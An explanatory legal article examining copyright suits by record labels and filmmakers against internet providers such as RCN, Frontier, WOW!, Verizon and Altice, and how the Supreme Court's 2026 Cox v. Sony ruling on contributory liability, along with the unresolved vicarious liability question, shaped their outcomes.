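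Beeler said the seventh user was the closest call. The user had answered a question about whether RCN passed on piracy notices by writing that the company seemed "fairly lax" and had no data caps. Beeler agreed that customers were a logical source of evidence about why people chose RCN. But this user seemed to care about the data caps, had posted before the period the lawsuit covered, and was unlikely to be the only person who could testify on the subject.

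The filmmakers tried again to unmask anonymous Reddit users in their suit against Grande, and Beeler refused again in July 2023. By then Grande had given them a list of the 118 IP addresses with the most alleged piracy, according to TorrentFreak's *Reddit Defeats Filmmakers' Second Attempt at Unmasking Anonymous Users*. The filmmakers had contacted some of the customers behind those addresses without learning much, but had not subpoenaed them, which made it hard to argue that only Reddit could help.

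Their third attempt to get the users' names, for the Frontier case, failed before both a magistrate judge and a district judge. The district judge found the request unduly burdensome, but remarked that it raised no First Amendment issue because the users had been discussing copyright infringement. The filmmakers asked the Ninth Circuit to adopt that view. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied in a brief that the Constitution protects talk about illegal acts. The appeal was still pending in March 2025. A month later, the filmmakers settled with Frontier and lost their main reason for wanting the names.

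Getting names from a provider was easier, at least once a case was under way. In the Frontier bankruptcy, the judge let the film companies subpoena Frontier for subscriber information (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, *Opinion Granting Movie Company Claimants' Request to Serve Cable Communications Act Subpoenas*). Rights holders had also tried a faster DMCA procedure that requires no lawsuit, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025 that they could not use it against a provider that only carries traffic (IPWatchdog, *Ninth Circuit Says Copyright Owner Can't Subpoena Cox for Names of Users*, 2025).

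### The suits that ended before the Cox ruling

In September 2022 a group led by Voltage sued AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, three of the largest providers in the country. TorrentFreak's *Filmmakers Sue AT&T to Block Pirate Sites & Disconnect Repeat Infringers* reports the filmmakers' allegation that a single AT&T address drew at least 1,000 notices. The filmmakers said they had sent Verizon more than 90,000 notices, according to Complete Music Update.

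The filmmakers withdrew all three suits on the same Friday, within about two weeks of filing the first. TorrentFreak found no explanation in the dismissal notices but suspected a common cause, since the suits were in three different districts. The filmmakers used a rule that lets a plaintiff drop a case unilaterally if the defendant has not yet answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment. The dismissals were without prejudice, so the filmmakers could sue again.

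The filmmakers do not appear to have sued Verizon a second time. TorrentFreak still named Verizon among their targets in April 2026, presumably because of the 2022 suit. By then the three-year limit for suing over the infringements in that complaint had passed, unless Verizon had agreed to pause the limit, as it had for the labels.

The Grande suit lasted longer, but the filmmakers dropped it on October 27, 2023, with a trial due the next year. Astound Broadband owns both Grande and RCN. In its press release, *Movie Producers Drop Copyright Lawsuit against Texas ISP* (2023), its general counsel said "we did not pay a cent" and called the outcome a complete vindication of Grande's copyright policy. The dismissal gave no reason and the filmmakers' lawyer declined to comment, so the vindication is Astound's interpretation. The claim about payment is more credible, since there was no settlement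 agreement.

Some accounts confuse this suit with the labels' case against Grande, which the Supreme Court reopened in April 2026. The filmmakers' suit had ended more than two years earlier and had nothing to do with *Cox*.

The filmmakers filed claims against Frontier in the bankruptcy court for infringement up to April 30, 2021, when the company emerged from bankruptcy, and sued in the district court over later infringement. Frontier argued that *Twitter v. Taamneh* ruled out all of these claims. Chief Bankruptcy Judge Martin Glenn disagreed in his 2024 *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Frontier's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*. He wrote that Frontier described *Twitter* as merely applying settled law, yet relied on it to overturn decades of that law.

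The filmmakers conceded in that dispute that they were not alleging intentional inducement, which they described as requiring more purposeful conduct. They argued that Frontier had acted by continuing to sell service to infringing customers, but after *Cox* that was no longer enough to make a provider liable.

The filmmakers avoided that problem by settling with Frontier in April 2025. The terms are private, but the settlement ended their demand for site blocking, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels and ISP Frontier Settle Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. Gizmodo pointed out that Frontier had an extra reason to settle because Verizon was buying it.

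### How the RCN and WOW! suits ended

By April 2026, the number of companies suing RCN had grown from 15 to 27. The *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* ended all their remaining claims, including the vicarious and DMCA ones, and left each side to pay its own costs. It gives no reason for the dismissal and does not mention a settlement. TorrentFreak's *Filmmakers Drop Piracy Liability Lawsuit Against ISP RCN* (2026) suggested that *Cox* had probably played a role. That seems right, since the filmmakers dropped the case less than four weeks after the decision. Still, they had dropped the Grande case, which involved some of the same defense lawyers, on similar terms when the law was much more favorable to them.

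The case against WOW! lasted another five weeks. It had grown from 57 films to about 375, which raised the maximum damages from roughly $8 million to $56 million. In March 2025 Judge Daniel Domenico refused to dismiss it. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Liability Lawsuit Against WOW! Survives Dismissal Attempt* reports that the filmmakers alleged 33,750 instances of infringement at more than 13,000 IP addresses, and that Domenico thought WOW!'s failure to investigate could amount to willful blindness. He also considered the case different from *Twitter*, because subscribers had pirated the films over WOW!'s own network.

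Reddit comments helped the filmmakers here. One customer had called WOW! "amazing on torrents" and recommended it to someone who wanted a less strict provider. Domenico found this enough to let the vicarious liability claim proceed, but he warned that the filmmakers would need admissible evidence at trial.

Both sides then asked him to decide whether WOW! qualified for the DMCA safe harbor. In March 2026 he declined to rule for either, because a reasonable jury could have gone either way on whether WOW! had actually enforced its termination policy. A trial might have answered that question, but TorrentFreak observed that *Cox* had made it less important, since Cox had lost its own safe harbor years earlier and still won. The WOW! case was dismissed with prejudice on May 28. TorrentFreak calls this a settlement, but the filing mentions no payment, and each side covered its own costs, as in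 the RCN case.

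## What the Supreme Court decided in Cox and why the main claim failed

The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. It rejected the theory behind the labels' and filmmakers' main claim, that a provider contributes to piracy by continuing to serve customers it knows are pirating. Two of the nine justices ruled for Cox on different grounds that would leave more room for future suits against providers.

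### The labels' case against Cox

The major labels and publishers sued Cox in 2018 over infringement in 2013 and 2014. Over roughly two years, their monitoring firm, MarkMonitor, sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified. Cox could not use the safe harbor because the Fourth Circuit had already ruled in BMG's case that it did not qualify during the same period.

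After a 12-day trial in 2019, the jury found Cox liable for willful contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded the $1 billion. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, by the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), the trial judge largely upheld the verdict but agreed with Cox that a recording and its underlying composition could together receive only one award. The same objection could have reduced the $1.6 billion figure against Altice.

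In 2024 the Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious infringement because Cox earned the same monthly fee whatever its customers did online. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement. The judges treated Cox's knowledge as established because Cox had not argued in the trial court that notices of past infringement failed to show that a subscriber would infringe again. They accepted that merely failing to prevent piracy does not prove an intent to cause it, but in their view the jury had seen evidence that Cox traced infringements to specific users and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue, expecting the piracy to continue. They ordered a new trial on damages because the $1 billion award covered both kinds of infringement.

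Both sides appealed. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal and declined to hear the labels' appeal on vicarious liability. Cox had also asked whether knowing about a subscriber's infringement is enough to make the provider's own infringement willful. The justices did not answer that question, though Ochoa infers from the rest of the ruling that knowledge alone is not enough.

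The justices heard arguments on December 1, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog. The site's analyst Ronald Mann wrote in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that they were so skeptical of the verdict that the outcome surprised nobody who had watched.

### Thomas's opinion

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the ten-page opinion for seven justices. Much of it covers facts and history, and the legal argument is short.

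Thomas began by noting that the Copyright Act has no express rule on liability for another person's infringement. When Congress wants that kind of liability, he wrote, it usually says so. The Court had recognized some forms of it anyway, but he was "loath to expand" them. This starting point mattered because it led him to treat the labels' theory as a request for something new, even though lower courts had applied it for decades.

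He then set out the rule that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A rights holder can prove that intent in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the provider sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A provider does neither merely by continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing.

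The tailoring route comes from *Sony v. Universal*, the 1984 case about the Betamax video recorder. Universal and Disney argued that Sony was liable because viewers used the machine to copy television programs. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because viewers could lawfully record a program to watch later. This gave the machine a substantial lawful use, even though some people would use it to make pirated copies.

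The inducement route comes from *Grokster* (2005), in which film studios and other copyright owners sued two distributors of file-sharing software. The Court held that the software's lawful uses did not protect a company that set out to promote piracy. It relied on the fact that the companies went after former Napster users, did not try to filter out infringing files, and sold advertising that earned more as use of the software grew. The Court added that the lack of filtering would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

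Thomas pointed out that the patent statute has the same two routes. He also cited three cases to show that knowledge alone had never been enough. In the oldest, *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), the Court held the producer of an unauthorized film of *Ben Hur* liable because it had advertised the film for public showings. The Court contrasted this with a liquor seller who merely knows that a buyer may use the liquor unlawfully. In the Betamax case, the Court had found no precedent for holding a seller liable just because it should have known that some customers would copy illegally.

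Thomas's third citation was the *Grokster* footnote warning that a failure to prevent infringement is not enough for liability, but he left out its qualification, "in the absence of other evidence of intent". The Fourth Circuit had quoted that qualification and treated Cox's wish to keep the revenue as such evidence. Thomas did not explain why it wasn't, but under his rule he did not need to, because a profit motive is neither encouragement nor a feature of the service.

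Justice Thomas did not cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), although he had also written that decision and Verizon had made it central to its motion to dismiss. He reached the result Verizon wanted from copyright cases alone, so he never had to decide whether a ruling on an antiterrorism statute applies to copyright.

Thomas applied the rule to Cox in two paragraphs. The labels had no evidence that Cox had promoted piracy, and Cox had discouraged it with warnings, suspensions and some terminations. Internet access obviously has lawful uses. The Fourth Circuit had not found otherwise on either point. Because Thomas had limited contributory liability to the two routes, the labels' contributory claim failed.

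Some summaries of the decision, including the law firm Kirkland's note to clients, *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony* (2026), say the majority relied partly on the fact that an IP address does not identify the person using it. Thomas mentions this in his account of the facts, but his rule does not depend on it. Cox would apparently have won even if it had known exactly who was pirating.

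### Why losing the safe harbor did not make Cox liable

The labels' best statutory argument was that the DMCA's protection for providers that terminate repeat infringers made sense only if providers that did not terminate them could be liable.

Thomas answered that the DMCA created defenses but imposed no new liability. Under 17 U.S.C. 512(l), a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbor does not count against its argument that it did not infringe. A provider outside the safe harbor therefore has the same liability it would have had without the DMCA.

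In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) explain why Congress would protect providers from a liability they did not have. In the 1990s the law on online copyright was chaotic, and some judges had indicated that a website could be liable for its users' infringement without knowing about it. Congress gave online companies some certainty while the courts worked out the rules. On their account, the protection was valuable in 1998 even if much of it later turned out to be unnecessary. This is a good answer to the labels' argument about logic. It is less convincing about what Congress wanted, since the termination requirement would have been odd to include if Congress did not care whether providers cut anyone off.

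### Sotomayor's separate opinion

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that contributory liability requires intent and that Cox had neither induced infringement nor sold a service tailored to it. But she objected to making those the only two grounds for contributory liability. The Court had said in *Grokster* that the Betamax decision did not rule out other forms of fault-based liability from the common law, and Thomas did not mention this. Sotomayor would have kept at least one of them, aiding and abetting.

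She also thought the majority had removed the reason to seek the safe harbor. An ordinary provider no longer risks contributory liability by ignoring infringement, so it has little need for protection. A provider that promotes piracy still needs protection, but it wouldn't qualify because it could hardly claim to have "reasonably implemented" a policy against repeat infringers. Cox's lawyer had agreed at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing under the rule Cox wanted. She and the lawyer both overstated this slightly, since the safe harbor also covers vicarious claims, which the Court did not address.

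Sotomayor gave two examples of what the majority's rule allows. A provider can sell a connection to a company it knows runs a website hosting only pirated works. It can also sell one to a customer who tells it that the other provider in town cut him off after years of piracy.

Aiding and abetting might cover cases like these. Sotomayor took its requirements from *Twitter* and from *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The defendant must take part in the wrongdoing with the aim of helping it succeed. A court can sometimes infer that aim from knowledge, because under the common law someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain is treated as having intended it. Sotomayor's example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. But the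 knowledge has to be specific. Mexico lost partly because it accused the gun makers of helping unidentified dealers, without pointing to particular illegal sales.

Cox won under this test because the notices identified connections, not the people using them. After three notices about a family home, Sotomayor wrote, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to use the connection to infringe again, but not which member of the household was responsible or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password. Cox knew even less about the connections it sold to university housing, hospitals, military bases and smaller regional providers, some of which served thousands of people. The labels had shown at most that Cox was indifferent to the piracy, which does not amount to aiding and abetting.

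This part of her opinion is not entirely convincing. She is right that a notice cannot identify the infringer, and the Fourth Circuit was imprecise when it wrote that Cox had traced infringements to "specific users". But she does not explain why it matters so much which member of a household is responsible. Cox dealt with the household as one customer and could only serve or disconnect the whole household. In her gun example, suppose someone left the gun at a house knowing that one of the residents would certainly use it to shoot somebody. That person would not seem much less guilty for not knowing which resident it would be.

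Sotomayor's opinion leaves room for liability in more cases than Mann suggests. Mann calls the disagreement between the two opinions narrow, and describes her as allowing liability when a provider takes affirmative steps to encourage infringement. But the majority already accepts liability for encouragement, which is inducement. In Sotomayor's store example, the provider encourages nothing and only makes a sale to someone who has announced what he will do.

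### The test applied to Verizon, Altice and RCN

The plaintiffs dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice, and the film companies dropped theirs against RCN, before any judge had applied *Cox* to them. The allegations in these suits are detailed enough to show how a judge would probably have ruled under the *Cox* test.

| What the plaintiffs had to show | Verizon | Altice | RCN (film companies) | What could have changed the result |
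|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers infringed | Over 340,000 notices | Over 70,000 notices | Over 5,400 notices | Nothing needed; the allegations were probably enough |
| The provider encouraged it through specific acts | Advertisements for fast downloads and for "sharing large files" | A Suddenlink commercial aimed at people who download songs | Continued service to known infringers | Advertising or sales advice that recommended the service for piracy |
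| Or the service had no substantial lawful use | Ordinary internet access | Ordinary internet access | Ordinary internet access | A separate product made for piracy |

The number of notices was the central fact in all three suits. Notices show that subscribers infringed and that the provider knew, but under Thomas's rule, no number of them can show that the provider intended the infringement.

The Altice plaintiffs came closest to showing inducement, because the Suddenlink commercial was at least about music, but it did not recommend piracy. The *Grokster* companies had sought customers among users of a service known for piracy. A similar case against Altice would have needed something like a campaign aimed at BitTorrent users, or sales staff telling customers they could share what they liked because Altice ignored complaints. Praise from pirates on Reddit, which the filmmakers tried hard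 to use, would not have been enough, because inducement depends on what the provider did.

The labels could have tried to distinguish Verizon from Cox. Thomas gave Cox credit for its warnings and suspensions, whereas Verizon had allegedly ignored the notices sent to its dedicated email address. A federal judge in California drew a similar distinction on March 31, 2026, six days after the ruling, in photographer Michael Grecco's suit against Twitter. Grecco said Twitter had ignored takedown requests for 111 of his pictures. The judge let his claims proceed and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, on the ground that Twitter had been notified and done nothing.

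This probably would not have saved the labels' claim. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, calls the footnote unpersuasive and suspects that the judge had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. The judge applied the old test of knowledge and material contribution and found that Twitter's failure to remove the pictures was not inducement. Twitter was also hosting the pictures and could have deleted them, while Verizon had nothing to delete. The labels would still have had to prove that Verizon encouraged piracy, not just that it failed to discourage it.

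The tailoring route was even less promising, since all three companies sold ordinary internet access. However, one later ruling suggests that a plaintiff can focus on a small part of a general product. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors alleged that NVIDIA had made scripts to download a dataset containing pirated books and included them in its software for building AI models, according to *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), a survey of the first decisions by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In May 2026 the judge let the claim proceed because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use, even though the software as a whole had lawful uses. A rights holder could copy this approach if a provider offered, say, an add-on for reaching pirate sites, but the plaintiffs did not accuse Verizon, Altice or RCN of offering anything like that.

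RCN makes much the same argument in the labels' separate suit against it. RCN's position, as Van der Sar summarizes it, is that there is no claim without inducement.

### The same suits under Sotomayor's test

Lower courts may still borrow from Sotomayor's test, even though it is not the law. In *The Cox Shock*, the law professor Guy Rub notes that after *Aereo*, a 2014 case about streaming broadcast television, lower courts kept applying a doctrine that the majority had ignored and only the dissent had endorsed. He thinks some judges could use Sotomayor's opinion in the same way, but admits that this would not be a faithful reading of the majority.

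Even so, the three suits would probably have failed as written. The 4,450 notices about a single Verizon address make it close to certain that someone would use the connection to pirate again, but Sotomayor accepted the same about Cox's customers and still ruled for Cox. The labels' accusation that Verizon had deliberately avoided learning more would not have helped either, because looking up the address would have given Verizon the name of the person paying the bill, who may not have been the person pirating.

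Sotomayor was judging the evidence from a finished trial, and she stressed that the plaintiffs had not shown that Cox had any way to identify the infringers. The labels suing Verizon might still have found such evidence, because their case had not got past the complaint. They could have asked to amend it and then searched Verizon's records for customers whom the company could identify as infringers, such as someone who lived alone or had admitted to a support agent that he was sharing the files. The Altice plaintiffs had less room to do this, because their case was almost ready for trial.

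Such a claim would have been much smaller. It would have covered only the works that those customers shared after Verizon knew about them, probably not all 17,335 on the labels' list. The film companies had less to lose from this narrowing because they had originally sued RCN over 32 films, and a few heavy file sharers could have accounted for most of those.

### Criticism and defense of the reasoning

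Few of the scholars who criticized Thomas's opinion wanted Cox to pay $1 billion. Laura Heymann, a law professor who had co-written a brief in the case, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) that the result was right but the explanation was inadequate. She noted that Thomas never mentioned *Gershwin*, the 1971 appeals court decision that hundreds of courts had relied on for the test of knowledge and material contribution. He also did not explain how his two routes to liability relate to each other or to intent, or whether they apply to goods as well as services.

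*Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony*, an excerpt from Paul Goldstein's copyright treatise, is harsher and calls the decision "ill-considered". Goldstein argues that in the Betamax case the Court asked an objective question about what a product could do, so that copyright owners could not control the market for ordinary equipment. In his view, Thomas turned this into evidence of what a company intended, which is subjective and harder for a business to predict. Goldstein also objects that "tailored to infringement" appears nowhere in earlier copyright law and is narrower than the Betamax test. This second objection may not matter much in practice, because Thomas defined the phrase using the older wording, so a judge who follows his definition will apply the older test.

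Goldstein also doubts that the ruling gives companies the certainty they might expect. In *Grokster* the Court counted a failure to filter as part of the evidence of inducement, so a plaintiff can still use a company's inaction against it if there is other evidence too. The risk is small for a provider like Verizon, but it is a reason not to advertise carelessly while ignoring notices.

Ochoa makes the most serious criticism, that Thomas moved from products to services without discussing the difference. After Sony sold a Betamax, it had nothing more to do with the buyer. It knew that some buyers would infringe but could not tell which. An internet provider deals with its customers every month, and once it has received notices it knows which accounts are involved. Cases about selling a product do not settle whether a company must end a continuing relationship after it learns how a particular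 customer is using the service.

Ochoa adds that the rule Thomas rejected is almost the same as the Supreme Court's rule for trademarks. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a manufacturer is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows is infringing a trademark. So the labels' theory had a basis in American law, even if Thomas had grounds for keeping it out of copyright.

Cotropia and Gibson, who had filed a brief supporting neither side, defend the ruling but concede that Thomas mischaracterized precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". They support it because it is workable and because lower courts had confused the conditions of the safe harbor with the rules for liability. They answer Sotomayor's example of the self-declared pirate by saying that the power company and a shop selling network cables would not be liable for serving him either.

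Their comparison does not fully answer Ochoa, since power companies do not receive thousands of notices about what customers do with their electricity. Even if they did, few people would want them to cut off a household's power because someone there had shared songs. This suggests that a household's dependence on its connection is a better reason to protect providers than the provider's lack of knowledge. Ochoa himself thinks that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. He would have preferred the Court to reach the same result through Sotomayor's reasoning.

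Jonathan Band (2026), in *Cox v. Sony*, argues that Thomas did not change the law. In his view, *Grokster* had already replaced the knowledge test with one based on culpable intent, and the lower courts failed to notice. He also points out that Thomas closely followed the reading of *Grokster* in the federal government's briefs. The official report of the decision lists Band as a lawyer for a technology trade group that supported Cox, so he was not a neutral observer.

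He is largely right about intent, which even Sotomayor agreed was necessary. His claim is weaker if he means that *Grokster* also allowed only two ways of proving it. Thomas took his wording of the two routes from a concurrence by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote for three justices and did not say that there were no others. The Court's main opinion in *Grokster* left room for other common-law rules. Thomas therefore added the limit himself, and it made the labels' notices and any internal emails about lost revenue irrelevant to contributory liability.

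Goldstein thinks the Court was trying to solve a problem that Congress should solve. He accepts that awards as large as the Cox verdict could ruin even a rich company, but he would have Congress rewrite the statutory damages provision and leave the liability rules alone. That change would have dealt more directly with the suits against Verizon and Altice. The labels could still have argued that a provider should act on thousands of notices, and the provider could have defended itself without risking billions of dollars.

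## Vicarious liability, the claim the ruling did not address

The labels and film companies had also accused the providers of vicarious infringement, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on that claim in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Justice Thomas wrote that the case "concerns contributory liability".

The labels had asked for up to $150,000 per work on each count, so a win on vicarious infringement alone could still have brought them $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Altice, as much as the claim that failed. They dropped it anyway and gave no reason in the filings that ended the suits. They probably did so because they would have had to prove that the providers profited from the piracy itself. They had failed to prove this against Cox, even with a full trial and the company's internal emails.

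Vicarious infringement requires control over the infringer and direct profit from the infringement. Neither element depends on intent, so the new test for contributory liability does not apply.

### Control over subscribers

In the *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* against Verizon and the *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* against Altice, the labels argued that the provider had control over the infringement because its contracts let it disconnect infringers and so stop the piracy.

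The providers replied that disconnecting a customer is different from controlling what the customer does. Grande said it could not block file-sharing software and that anyone it cut off could sign up with a competitor. Altice cited a Ninth Circuit decision in favor of Visa, which could refuse to process payments for infringing websites but did not control the infringement there.

Trial judges mostly sided with the rights holders on this point, but the Fourth Circuit did not reach it in the Cox case. Cox told the Supreme Court in its *Brief in Opposition* (2024) that it would raise lack of control as a second defense, because it could neither monitor where its customers went online nor block particular sites. Thomas later wrote that providers "cannot directly control how their Internet services are used". This does not settle the question, because he was describing the facts in a case about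 a different claim. Verizon and Altice would surely have quoted it if the lawsuits against them had continued.

The usual comparison with a dance hall is imperfect because the hall's owner can tell the band to skip one song, while a provider can only cut off the whole household. Still, the test is whether the defendant can stop or limit the infringement, and disconnection at least limits it. The providers had a much better defense on whether they profited from the infringement.

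### The Fourth Circuit's ruling on profit

The labels argued that providers profited from piracy mainly by continuing to collect fees from pirates they didn't disconnect. The trial judge in Cox had accepted this argument. The evidence included a message in which a Cox employee expected a customer to infringe again but gave him another chance, noting that "[h]e pays 317.63 a month".

The appeals court reversed on February 20, 2024. Judge Rushing wrote in the opinion, which opens the Fourth Circuit's *Appendix* (2024), that subscribers paid Cox a flat monthly fee "no matter what they did online". Cox would lose money by canceling any subscription, but this showed only that it profited from selling internet access.

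Rushing compared Cox with defendants in earlier cases, where the infringement itself brought in money or customers. A department store was liable for bootleg records that a concessionaire sold on its premises, because it took a percentage of every sale. The operator of a swap meet took no commission, but cheap counterfeit recordings attracted visitors who paid for admission and parking. Napster's future revenue depended on attracting more users, and more pirated music attracted more of them.

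AOL, by contrast, avoided vicarious liability for pirated material in an online forum that its subscribers could reach. The plaintiff had no evidence that anyone had joined AOL for that material or left when AOL blocked it. Rushing thought the labels also lacked such evidence against Cox.

One of the labels' two further arguments relied on the amount of piracy: file sharing between users made up about 13 percent of Cox's traffic, and over 99 percent of that sharing was infringing. Rushing answered that people need the internet for countless reasons, so heavy piracy on a network does not show that customers chose that network in order to pirate.

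The labels also argued that pirates paid Cox more. Home customers with 20 or more notices had higher average bills than those with one or two, and Cox had advertised its speeds by how quickly a customer could download songs. But legal streaming and video games also use a lot of data, and a large household may need a fast plan. The labels' expert did not claim to know why any customer had bought a fast plan.

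### Two subscribers on the same plan

Suppose Ann and Ben each pay $80 a month for the same internet plan. Ann watches films on a paid streaming service. Ben pirates music, and the provider has received 100 infringement notices about him.

If Ben stops pirating but keeps his connection, the provider still gets $80 from him. Disconnecting him would lose the provider $80, but so would disconnecting Ann. The labels compared keeping Ben as a customer with disconnecting him, which measures the value of his subscription. The Fourth Circuit compared Ben pirating with Ben not pirating. That comparison fits better because the legal test is whether the provider profits from the infringement.

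The answer changes if piracy affects what Ben buys. If he would have chosen a $50 plan without it, $30 of his monthly bill comes from piracy. If he chose this provider over a competitor because it ignored notices, the whole $80 comes from piracy. The Fourth Circuit accepted that either kind of benefit could count.

Rushing wrote that Cox would have received the same fees even if all its subscribers had stopped infringing. This is probably not quite true, because at least a few of Cox's about six million customers must have paid for extra speed in order to pirate. But the labels had to prove this, and they had not identified any such customer.

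The labels also alleged that Verizon saved money by not running an effective program against repeat infringers. This argument is weak too, because if Ben had never pirated anything, the provider would have had no notices about him to process. At most, ignoring the notices spared Verizon a cost that piracy had created.

If ordinary subscription fees counted as profit from piracy, every provider would meet both elements of vicarious liability, because every provider charges fees and can disconnect its customers. Vicarious liability does not require knowledge, so a provider could be liable even for infringement that nobody had reported to it. Cox somewhat overstated the danger when it warned that providers would be strictly liable for every infringement on their networks, because the DMCA safe harbor would still protect a provider that properly enforced a termination policy. But providers would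 then depend almost entirely on the safe harbor, whose conditions are vague.

### The petition the Supreme Court declined

On August 16, 2024, the labels petitioned the Supreme Court to review the Fourth Circuit's ruling. As Cox quotes the petition, they proposed that a defendant should be liable if it "expects to profit from the broader operation in which the infringement occurs". Cox answered that no appeals court had adopted that rule and that the labels had not proposed it in the lower courts. It also said the labels no longer disputed the Fourth Circuit's assessment of the evidence.

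The docket for No. 24-181, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Music Entertainment, et al. v. Cox Communications, Inc., et al* (2024), shows that the justices asked for the federal government's views in November 2024 and denied the petition on June 30, 2025. The denial set no precedent and did not mean that the justices agreed with the lower court, but it made the labels' loss on this claim against Cox final. When the Court rejected their contributory claim nine months later, the labels had no other basis for holding Cox liable.

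### Different rulings in other courts

The Fourth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. The Verizon case was in New York, the Altice case in Texas and the RCN cases in New Jersey, each in a different circuit. Judges there could follow the Fourth Circuit's reasoning but did not have to. The trial courts had already disagreed about vicarious claims against providers.

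| Provider (plaintiffs) | Court | Year | Stage | Vicarious claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grande (labels) | Texas (Western) | 2018 | Motion to dismiss | Dismissed |
| Charter (labels) | Colorado | 2020 | Motion to dismiss | Allowed to proceed |
| Bright House (labels) | Florida (Middle) | 2020 | Motion to dismiss | Dismissed |
| RCN (labels) | New Jersey | 2020 | Motion to dismiss | Allowed to proceed |
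| RCN (film companies) | New Jersey | 2022 | Motion to dismiss | Allowed to proceed |
| Altice (BMG, Universal, Concord) | Texas (Eastern) | 2023 | Motion to dismiss | Allowed to proceed |
| Cox (labels) | Fourth Circuit | 2024 | Appeal after trial | Rejected |
| WOW! (film companies) | Colorado | 2025 | Motion to dismiss | Allowed to proceed |
| Verizon (labels) | New York (Southern) | – | Motion to dismiss | No reported ruling |

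In the U.S. District Court's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Grande Communications Networks LLC et al* (2018), Magistrate Judge Andrew Austin found that Grande's power to disconnect people was enough to show control. But the labels also had to allege that customers chose Grande because it was lax about piracy, and they had alleged only that the availability of music attracted customers. Austin pointed out that the same music was available through any provider, so their theory "would impose liability on every ISP".

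The U.S. District Court (2018) adopted Austin's recommendation and dismissed the vicarious claim with prejudice. The labels later tried to revive it with new evidence, but the magistrate judge recommended against that too, according to Techdirt's *Court Shoots Down Record Label's Attempt To Expand The Definition Of 'Vicarious'*.

The labels seem to have learned from this. Their complaints against Altice and Verizon made, almost word for word, the allegation that Austin had found missing, that each provider's inaction drew subscribers who wanted to infringe "Plaintiffs' (and others') copyrights".

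In *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC et al v. Altice USA, Inc. et al* (2023), Judge Gilstrap of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas accepted a similar allegation from BMG, Universal and Concord. Altice had argued that the law required piracy to be the main reason customers subscribed, and that it was at most "an added benefit" for a few of them. Gilstrap held that piracy only had to make the service more attractive. He also counted the fees from infringing subscribers as a benefit to Altice, an argument the Fourth Circuit rejected nine months later.

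Judges elsewhere also let such claims go forward. In the labels' suit against RCN, the New Jersey court noted that other courts disagreed about the "main draw" question but found the complaint sufficient for that stage, according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The firm's *Warner Records Inc. v. Charter Communications Inc* (2020) reports that Charter made much the same arguments about profit and control in Colorado and lost.

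The rulings conflict less than the table suggests. The trial judges decided only whether the rights holders had plausibly alleged that piracy drew customers, while the Fourth Circuit decided whether the labels had proved it. A judge could have let the claim against Verizon proceed and still ruled for Verizon later for lack of evidence.

The Altice suit that the plaintiffs dropped in April 2026 had Gilstrap's initials in its case number, so they could expect a judge sympathetic to their theory. But the case was close to trial, and they needed evidence for a jury. Any appeal would also have gone to the Fifth Circuit, where Altice could have relied on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning.

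### What might prove a direct benefit

The AOL case suggests looking at what customers do when piracy becomes harder. If a provider started enforcing its policy and many of the customers it warned then canceled or moved to cheaper plans, that would be good evidence that piracy had been bringing in revenue. The labels might have found this pattern in Verizon's billing records if Verizon had enforced its policy enough to produce it.

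Faster plans could also be evidence, but a higher average bill among pirates is not enough, because a household with four teenagers may buy a faster plan for reasons other than piracy and also draw more notices. The labels would have needed to compare similar households or find customers who said why they had upgraded. The filmmakers' long effort to identify a few Reddit users shows how hard such customers were to find.

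Advertising would help a plaintiff most if it promoted the provider's tolerance of piracy. The labels cited Verizon's and Altice's advertising about speed, but similar advertising by Cox had not persuaded the Fourth Circuit. A promise to ignore infringement notices would be much stronger evidence, because it would appeal mainly to people who expected to receive them.

### DISH v. Virtual Systems

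Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company, did advertise in roughly that way, using the phrase "DMCA-Ignored" to market servers. The pay-TV company DISH Network sued it in 2024 for ignoring more than 500 takedown notices while pirate streaming services used its servers to show DISH's channels. Virtual Systems did not respond to the lawsuit, and DISH won a default judgment of $41.85 million in November 2025.

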